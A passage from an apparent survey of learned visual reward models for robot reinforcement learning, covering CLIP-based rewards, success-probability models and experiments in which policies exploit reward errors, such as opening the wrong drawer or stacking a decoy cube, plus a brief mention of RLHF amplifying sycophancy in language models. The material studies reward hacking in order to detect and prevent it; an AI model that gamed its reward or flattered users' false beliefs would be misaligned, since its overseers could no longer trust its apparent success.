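Here s is the embedding of the image and g is the embedding of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. The term proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through the embeddings of the two sentences. With α at 0, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. With α at 1, the result depends only on the image's position along that line. The projection is meant to discard visual details that don't distinguish kneeling from the robot's default state, but it may also discard details that matter. Intermediate values of α mostly worked better than either extreme.

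Agents trained with these rewards succeeded 100% of the time on CartPole and the textured MountainCar for most values of α. Rocamonde and colleagues could not train a successful agent on the plain MountainCar, although its reward peaked in roughly the right place. The result fits their explanation that plain graphics are too unlike CLIP's training images.

A similar effect appeared when a simulated humanoid was trained to kneel. The success rate was 36% with the original graphics, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with both those textures and a better camera position. The instruction stayed the same, so these differences came from how the scene looked.

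However, each map varies only one quantity, which directly measures the task. Neither has a separate hand whose position could produce a false peak. The MountainCar plot also leaves out speed, which the car has to build up by rocking back and forth to make the climb. Two states at the same position can therefore differ greatly in how close the car is to succeeding.

Rocamonde and colleagues also measured how well CLIP's reward separated images that people had labelled as showing the goal from images that didn't show it. They used the EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind is

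D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. A perfect correlation gives a distance of 0, and no correlation gives about 0.71. Over the four corners of the drawer surface, the success-only rule has a distance of 0.71 and the second rule one of 0.09. If the test used only the five frames of the successful clip, with the last one labelled as the goal, the success-only rule's distance would fall to 0.38. The states in the test therefore have a large influence on the result.

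For kneeling, the distance improved steadily with the size of the CLIP model, but the policy's success rate was 0% with each of the three smaller models and 100% with the largest. Even with the largest model, the humanoid succeeded at "hands on hips" in only 64% of attempts and at "arms crossed" in none. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish these poses from ordinary standing. If so, the reward would have a plateau there, but they did not map the reward for these poses.

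### Smoothness along VIP's videos

No one appears to have published a full map over hand and object positions for VIP or any other reward trained on human video. The closest evidence is the measurements that Ma and colleagues made along recorded videos.

The share of bumps on robot videos was 24% for VIP and 37% and 38% for two standard image networks. VIP had fewer bumps on the robot videos than on Ego4D, its training data. Ma and colleagues point out that the robot videos are visually simpler and that each shows a complete task.

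In the robot videos, VIP gave about 20% more small positive rewards than R3M and almost no extreme rewards, positive or negative.

The measurements are weak evidence of whether these small, steady rewards come from the task. In the drawer clip, the reward from the success-only rule rises by exactly 0.25 at every step, while the reward from the rule fitted with a failure rises by about 0.04, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.50. The success-only rule does at least as well on either test of smoothness, although it doesn't depend on the drawer. Its reward would rise just as smoothly if the robot missed the handle and completed the motion.

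Ma and colleagues' proof that the distance shrinks along the shortest route to the goal also doesn't cover states away from that route. Their planning experiments do reach such states. When the planner compared more candidate movements at each step, VIP's average success rate rose to 44%, while several other models did worse. Ma and colleagues infer that the other models' reward surfaces contain false peaks, which a more thorough search is more likely to find. VIP's surface is probably better in the region the planner explored, but we can't tell from a success rate where its remaining errors are.

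A full map of VIP's reward would take little work. The trained model is public and scores single images, and the simulated kitchen has a sliding cabinet door that could replace the drawer. Covering every combination of twenty hand positions and twenty door positions from three cameras would require only 1,200 images.

### Progress compared with the probability of success

The right shape for a surface also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues note that some models estimate a percentage of progress and others a probability of success. A robot holding a bowl above a plate has made most of the progress, but if it usually drops the bowl at this point, its probability of success is still low.

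Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a model to estimate that probability:

rₜ = P(S = 1 | o₀, …, oₜ)

Here S is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and o₀ to oₜ are the images so far. The probability depends on both the state and the robot's policy, so a map of it becomes outdated when the policy improves.

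A correct probability can't rise on average from one step to the next. Suppose it is 0.6 when the gripper closes. If the grip holds in three out of four attempts and the probability then rises to 0.8, it must fall to 0 when the grip fails, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Time labels, in contrast, rise at every step of every video.

The model, eVTA₀, is a version of Qwen3-VL 4B trained on simulated robot attempts, not human video. For each of two benchmarks, Wu and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts, of which 890 succeeded and 710 failed. The training target for the last moment of an attempt is the attempt's outcome. For each earlier moment, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes when given one more frame. Information about the outcome thus spreads backwards through the attempt.

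The table gives the average results on LIBERO. VROC measures whether a model's score falls when a successful video plays backwards, and higher is better. The error measures how far the final score is from the outcome, and τ measures how well the model separates successes from failures.

| Model | VOC | VROC | Error | τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GVL with GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
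| TOPReward 8B | 0.76 | −0.34 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| VLAC-8B, fine-tuned | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| eVTA₀ | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

TOPReward's negative VROC means that its score tended to rise when the video played backwards, as a frame count would, instead of falling. A score that tracked only the hand's position would still pass both tests, because the hand retraces its path in the reversed video.

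On Meta-World, eVTA₀ had a VROC of 0.44 and a τ of 0.94, compared with 0.15 and 0.65 for the fine-tuned Robometer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting success instead of progress, because the models' training data also differed. eVTA₀ learned from attempts by robot policies much like those in the test, whereas Robometer was fine-tuned on 400 demonstrations and 452 failures made by disturbing demonstrated movements. The error measure also favours eVTA₀, because a progress model can properly give partial credit to a failed attempt.

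In one plotted failure, the robot lifted a bowl but tipped it over while placing it. eVTA₀'s score rose with the lift and fell when the placement became unstable, while Robometer's stayed high. In a successful attempt, eVTA₀'s score stayed fairly low after the grasp and rose sharply only near the plate. The low score after the grasp may be accurate, since a robot that has grasped a bowl may still drop it.

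Wu and colleagues also trained a simpler version that used the final outcome as the target for every frame. In theory, both versions estimate the same probability, and both scored finished attempts well, with errors of 0.04 and 0.06. But the simpler version's VOC and VROC were both only 0.37. Two models can therefore give similar scores at the end of an attempt and very different scores along the way.

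Increasing the history from one frame to five improved the results, but longer histories made the model worse at detecting reversed motion and separating failures from successes. Wu and colleagues suggest that with these longer histories, the model continues to count earlier progress after the robot has gone off course.

Their treatment of failures could bring back an appearance cue. They gave failed attempts a final target above 0 if the attempts resembled successful ones in the features of another video model. This makes sense for a robot that ran out of time just before finishing. But if those features mostly capture the arm's motion, a robot that missed the handle and then made a convincing pulling motion would also get a high target.

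## Policy training as a test of the reward

Policy training shows which reward errors a particular robot can reach and exploit. A map of the reward includes states the robot may never reach, and a benchmark counts errors on other policies' attempts. A high score for a closed drawer does little harm if the arm never gets into the position that earns it. Such an error becomes harmful when the robot finds such a position and scores higher there than on its usual attempts, as apparently happened in Verghese and Atkeson's cloth experiment, where the robot learned to skip the grasp.

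The test needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated nut-assembly task with only the scores of a general vision-language model as its reward. The scores rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. Without the simulator's record of completion, the rising scores would have looked like learning. It also helps to run the training again with the true reward, because if the policy still fails, the learned reward may not be the cause.

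### False positives and missed successes in games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether false positives harm learning more than missed successes. The agents followed written instructions in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; a Minigrid task of visiting objects in a set order; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The learned rewards used CLIP, fine-tuned on expert play from each game, to compare embeddings of the agent's play and the instruction. One reward, Pixl2R, used only the current frame, and another, ELLM-, used changes over several frames.

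The scores below combine success rates on the steps of each task, and their scales differ between games. DEIR is an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Agents trained with the learned rewards did worse than agents with no added reward in Minigrid and Crafter, and no better in Montezuma, where agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. Both rewards had looked accurate on Crafter test clips, where about 98% of the matches they accepted were correct, but an agent that is still learning produces very different footage from an expert.

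False positives may not explain the whole deficit. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions also held the agent back, because it didn't cover events such as a zombie attack. Huang and colleagues therefore built artificial rewards from the games' internal data to control the errors. One version didn't reward some of the steps the agent completed. Another rewarded every completed step but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations. The false positives reduced the final score more than the missed successes did.

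In another experiment, the agent had to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Every agent in the table received an exploration bonus. The middle column shows how much reward the agent collected over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

| Artificial reward | Reward over training | Reached the exit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
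| Small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for steps done out of order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The agent that was rewarded for steps done out of order kept heading for the last door without fetching the key. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no artificial reward as the extreme case of missed successes, and it did better than both agents whose rewards included false positives.

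Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment shows that false positives can cause this kind of damage. The small rewards near each target resemble a hand-proximity cue, since the agent earned them just for being close. However, the artificial rewards used coordinates instead of images, so they can't show how often a visual reward makes such errors or which cue causes them. The two kinds of error also differed in size. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, in which true rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the effect of false positives.

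To fix this, they propose giving a reward only once, when the match with the instruction passes a strict threshold, and giving less for instructions that seem to be fulfilled suspiciously often. With this change, Pixl2R's score rose from 12.4 to 37.5 in Minigrid and from 0.142 to 0.162 in Montezuma. In Crafter it fell from 9.4 to 7.95, probably because survival there requires repeating actions such as drinking.

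### Opening the wrong drawer

An engineer can at least tell from poor performance that something is wrong. The preprint *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports robots that got better at the task but also became more likely to carry it out on the wrong object.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. It was a wrong-object failure if the robot missed this target and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Outcomes were determined from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward models could not access.

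The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with the middle drawer's true opening as the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

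| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training method | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five runs that used Robometer as the reward, and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five that used true completion. Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result. The starting policy, task and algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

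Both learned rewards in the table were trained mainly on robot recordings, so neither relied on human video alone. Lee and colleagues added altered instructions to RoboReward's training, but these were not enough to prevent the problem here.

In their published method for training robots with Robometer, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues reward progress at each step and end the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this success test was positive for 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures.

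Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different drawer layout and a policy that had already trained with learned rewards. Training with Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8, while training with true completion raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. They also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had previously opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, and 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training mostly replaced attempts that had achieved little, and the reward scored opening either drawer as an improvement on those attempts.

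The problem carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran policies from the first simulated experiment on a real arm and cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with true completion as the reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

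### Why an accurate reward model can miss the problem

A common way to check a reward model is to compute its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was only 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. For the other 352, the AUROC was 0.914, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

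(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had given every wrong-drawer failure a higher score than every success, the AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts to find out whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named. They kept the frames and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened the upper drawer instead |
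| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The cup instruction reduced the scores to almost nothing, so Robometer used the instruction to identify the type of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. RoboReward 8B showed the same error, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one. Both models rewarded the appearance of an open drawer, regardless of which drawer it was.

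The mismatched videos in Robometer's training may explain this pattern, because a model can reject many of them from the type of action alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene. They also tried subtracting each attempt's score for the top drawer from its score for the middle one, but this ranked most wrong-drawer failures above the successes.

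### Which outcomes become more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the drawer results with a standard model of reinforcement learning. In this model, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new policy's distribution of attempts differs from the old one. The best policy under this penalty gives each possible attempt τ a probability of

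π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the reward. A large β means weak optimization, because the penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. In that case, the share p of attempts with outcome c changes by approximately

Δp(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (r̄_c − r̄) / β

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's original share, r̄_c is its mean reward, and r̄ is the mean reward of the attempts it competes with. An outcome therefore becomes more frequent if its mean reward is higher than r̄, even if successful attempts score higher still.

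On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall mean of 0.32. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, which is 0.29 above the mean, and successes averaged 0.64, which is 0.32 above. The remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. For illustration, if 1/β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to about 20% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to about 16%, while other failures fall from 69% to 64%.

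To predict the size of the changes, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, and the actual increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. The estimates were less accurate for some other rewards, so the direction of a change is easier to predict than its size. In one case, the predicted increase in success was 27.7 points and the actual increase was 15.5.

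In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the same condition for language models that become more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs after training. They also point out that the mean score is not enough when optimization is strong, because the highest scores then dominate. Suppose every success scores 0.5, while nine out of ten failures of some type score 0 and the tenth scores 1. The failures have a mean of 0.1, so weak optimization favours success. But when 1/β is 10, a failure has an average weight of about 2,200, compared with 148 for a success.

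The rule also can't predict behaviour that the starting policy never produces, because an outcome with a share of zero stays at zero in the formula, while real training can produce new behaviour. If none of the starting policy's attempts at folding a cloth had skipped the grasp, applying the rule to those attempts would not have revealed the risk that training could produce a policy that skips it.

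### Stronger optimization and the results for LIV

Luo and colleagues also ran a more restricted kind of training. Their policies generate movements by refining random noise, so they kept the policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 noise sequences. The selector could favor the sequences that scored best, but it was much less able to find new movements.

In five drawer runs of this kind with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 18% to 83% of test attempts, while successes fell from 19% to 7%. This is the more familiar form of reward exploitation, and simply checking the success rate would have caught it.

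The restricted training included LIV, the only reward in the study whose pre-training used video of people but no robots. In the stacking task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a second cube, the decoy. LIV's reward was the similarity between the last camera image and the instruction. The results with a blue decoy, added up over four runs, were:

| Selector | Stacked the red cube | Stacked the blue cube |
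| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32% | 28% |
| Trained with LIV | 6% | 69% |
| Trained with true completion | 88% | 7% |

LIV's score rose in every run that used it as the reward. It fell in every run that used true completion as the reward, although those policies learned the task. So in this setting, LIV gave higher scores to policies that usually stacked the wrong cube than to policies that usually stacked the right one.

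The decoy's colour evidently mattered, because none of the four LIV runs showed a clear increase in wrong stacks when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the image raised the score. The error may not be a shortcut that LIV learned from people. LIV was trained on video of real kitchens, and its scores may be unreliable for images of a simulated robot and coloured cubes.

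On the drawer task, none of six LIV runs clearly increased wrong-drawer failures. In the four runs where LIV's score rose most, wrong-drawer failures fell by 5 to 11 out of 64, but successes hardly improved or declined, and more attempts opened neither drawer far enough. LIV's score rose without the robot getting better at the task, which would not have been apparent from a count of wrong-object failures alone.

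### Predictions made before training

The explanation of Robometer's drawer result came after the outcome of the training runs was known. For the stacking task, Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training the full policy with Robometer.

The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half with the red cube and half with the decoy, so it mostly chose a cube by its position on the table. Choosing one position meant giving up the other, so the rule now required comparing a wrong stack mainly with a correct stack instead of with every other attempt.

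Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if a near-red decoy was always in that position. The table shows the mean scores before training and the share of wrong stacks before and after training.

| Placement | Score for wrong stack | Score for correct stack | Wrong stacks |
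| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training with the true reward removed every wrong stack, so the task itself didn't force the robot to choose the decoy. Swapping the two cubes was enough to make the same reward model useful instead of harmful, with a final success rate of 88%.

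The third placement included the same near-red decoy that the robot learned to stack in the first. Robometer still overvalued that decoy, but it gave low scores to stacks of the blue one. The policy made a single choice of position for both decoys, and the target's position gave a higher reward on average. An error in the reward can thus remain harmless until the policy can exploit it separately from the cases that are scored correctly.

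Luo and colleagues use the rule as a check before training. An engineer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training is likely to make those failures more common. The check used 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies that trained the full policy, and seven of those predictions were made before training.

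The check requires someone to name the failure in advance and choose what to compare its score with. In the second stacking placement, comparing the score for wrong stacks (0.52) with the mean of all attempts (0.34) would have given the wrong prediction.

### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

Luo and colleagues also used the simulator to remove the opened upper drawer as a cue. After each attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, re-rendered the eight frames, and gave them to the same Robometer model. The robot and the middle drawer stayed as they were in the original frames.

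Editing the frames to show the upper drawer closed reduced the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Other failures averaged about 0.20 in the edited frames, so wrong-drawer attempts no longer scored higher than other failures. The arm's movements were unchanged, so most of the false reward came from the visibly open drawer rather than the arm's position or motion. The edited frames can look unrealistic, with the gripper pulling at nothing, and this may also have lowered the scores.

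Training on the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training with true completion produced. In the harmful stacking placement, success rose from 19% to 82%, and no wrong stacks remained. On the physical robot, the resulting drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores.

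Two controls support the explanation. When Luo and colleagues re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, the robot still learned to choose the wrong object. They also withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This rule was too strict for the drawer task, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer slightly. Training with it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

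Re-rendering needs the position of every object and a list of the objects that the instruction names, but it doesn't need labels for success or failure. Luo and colleagues could use it for a physical robot only because they had trained the policies in a matching simulator. The method also fails to correct some false rewards. If a robot puts the right cup in the wrong place, re-rendering leaves the cup there because the instruction names it, so the attempt can keep its false reward.

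The experiments with full policy training cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and the physical trials cover only the drawer. Both simulated tasks place a plausible wrong object next to the target, and the starting policies already chose it in 14% to 20% of attempts. A policy that rarely touches the wrong object would have fewer chances to learn this failure, even from the same reward.
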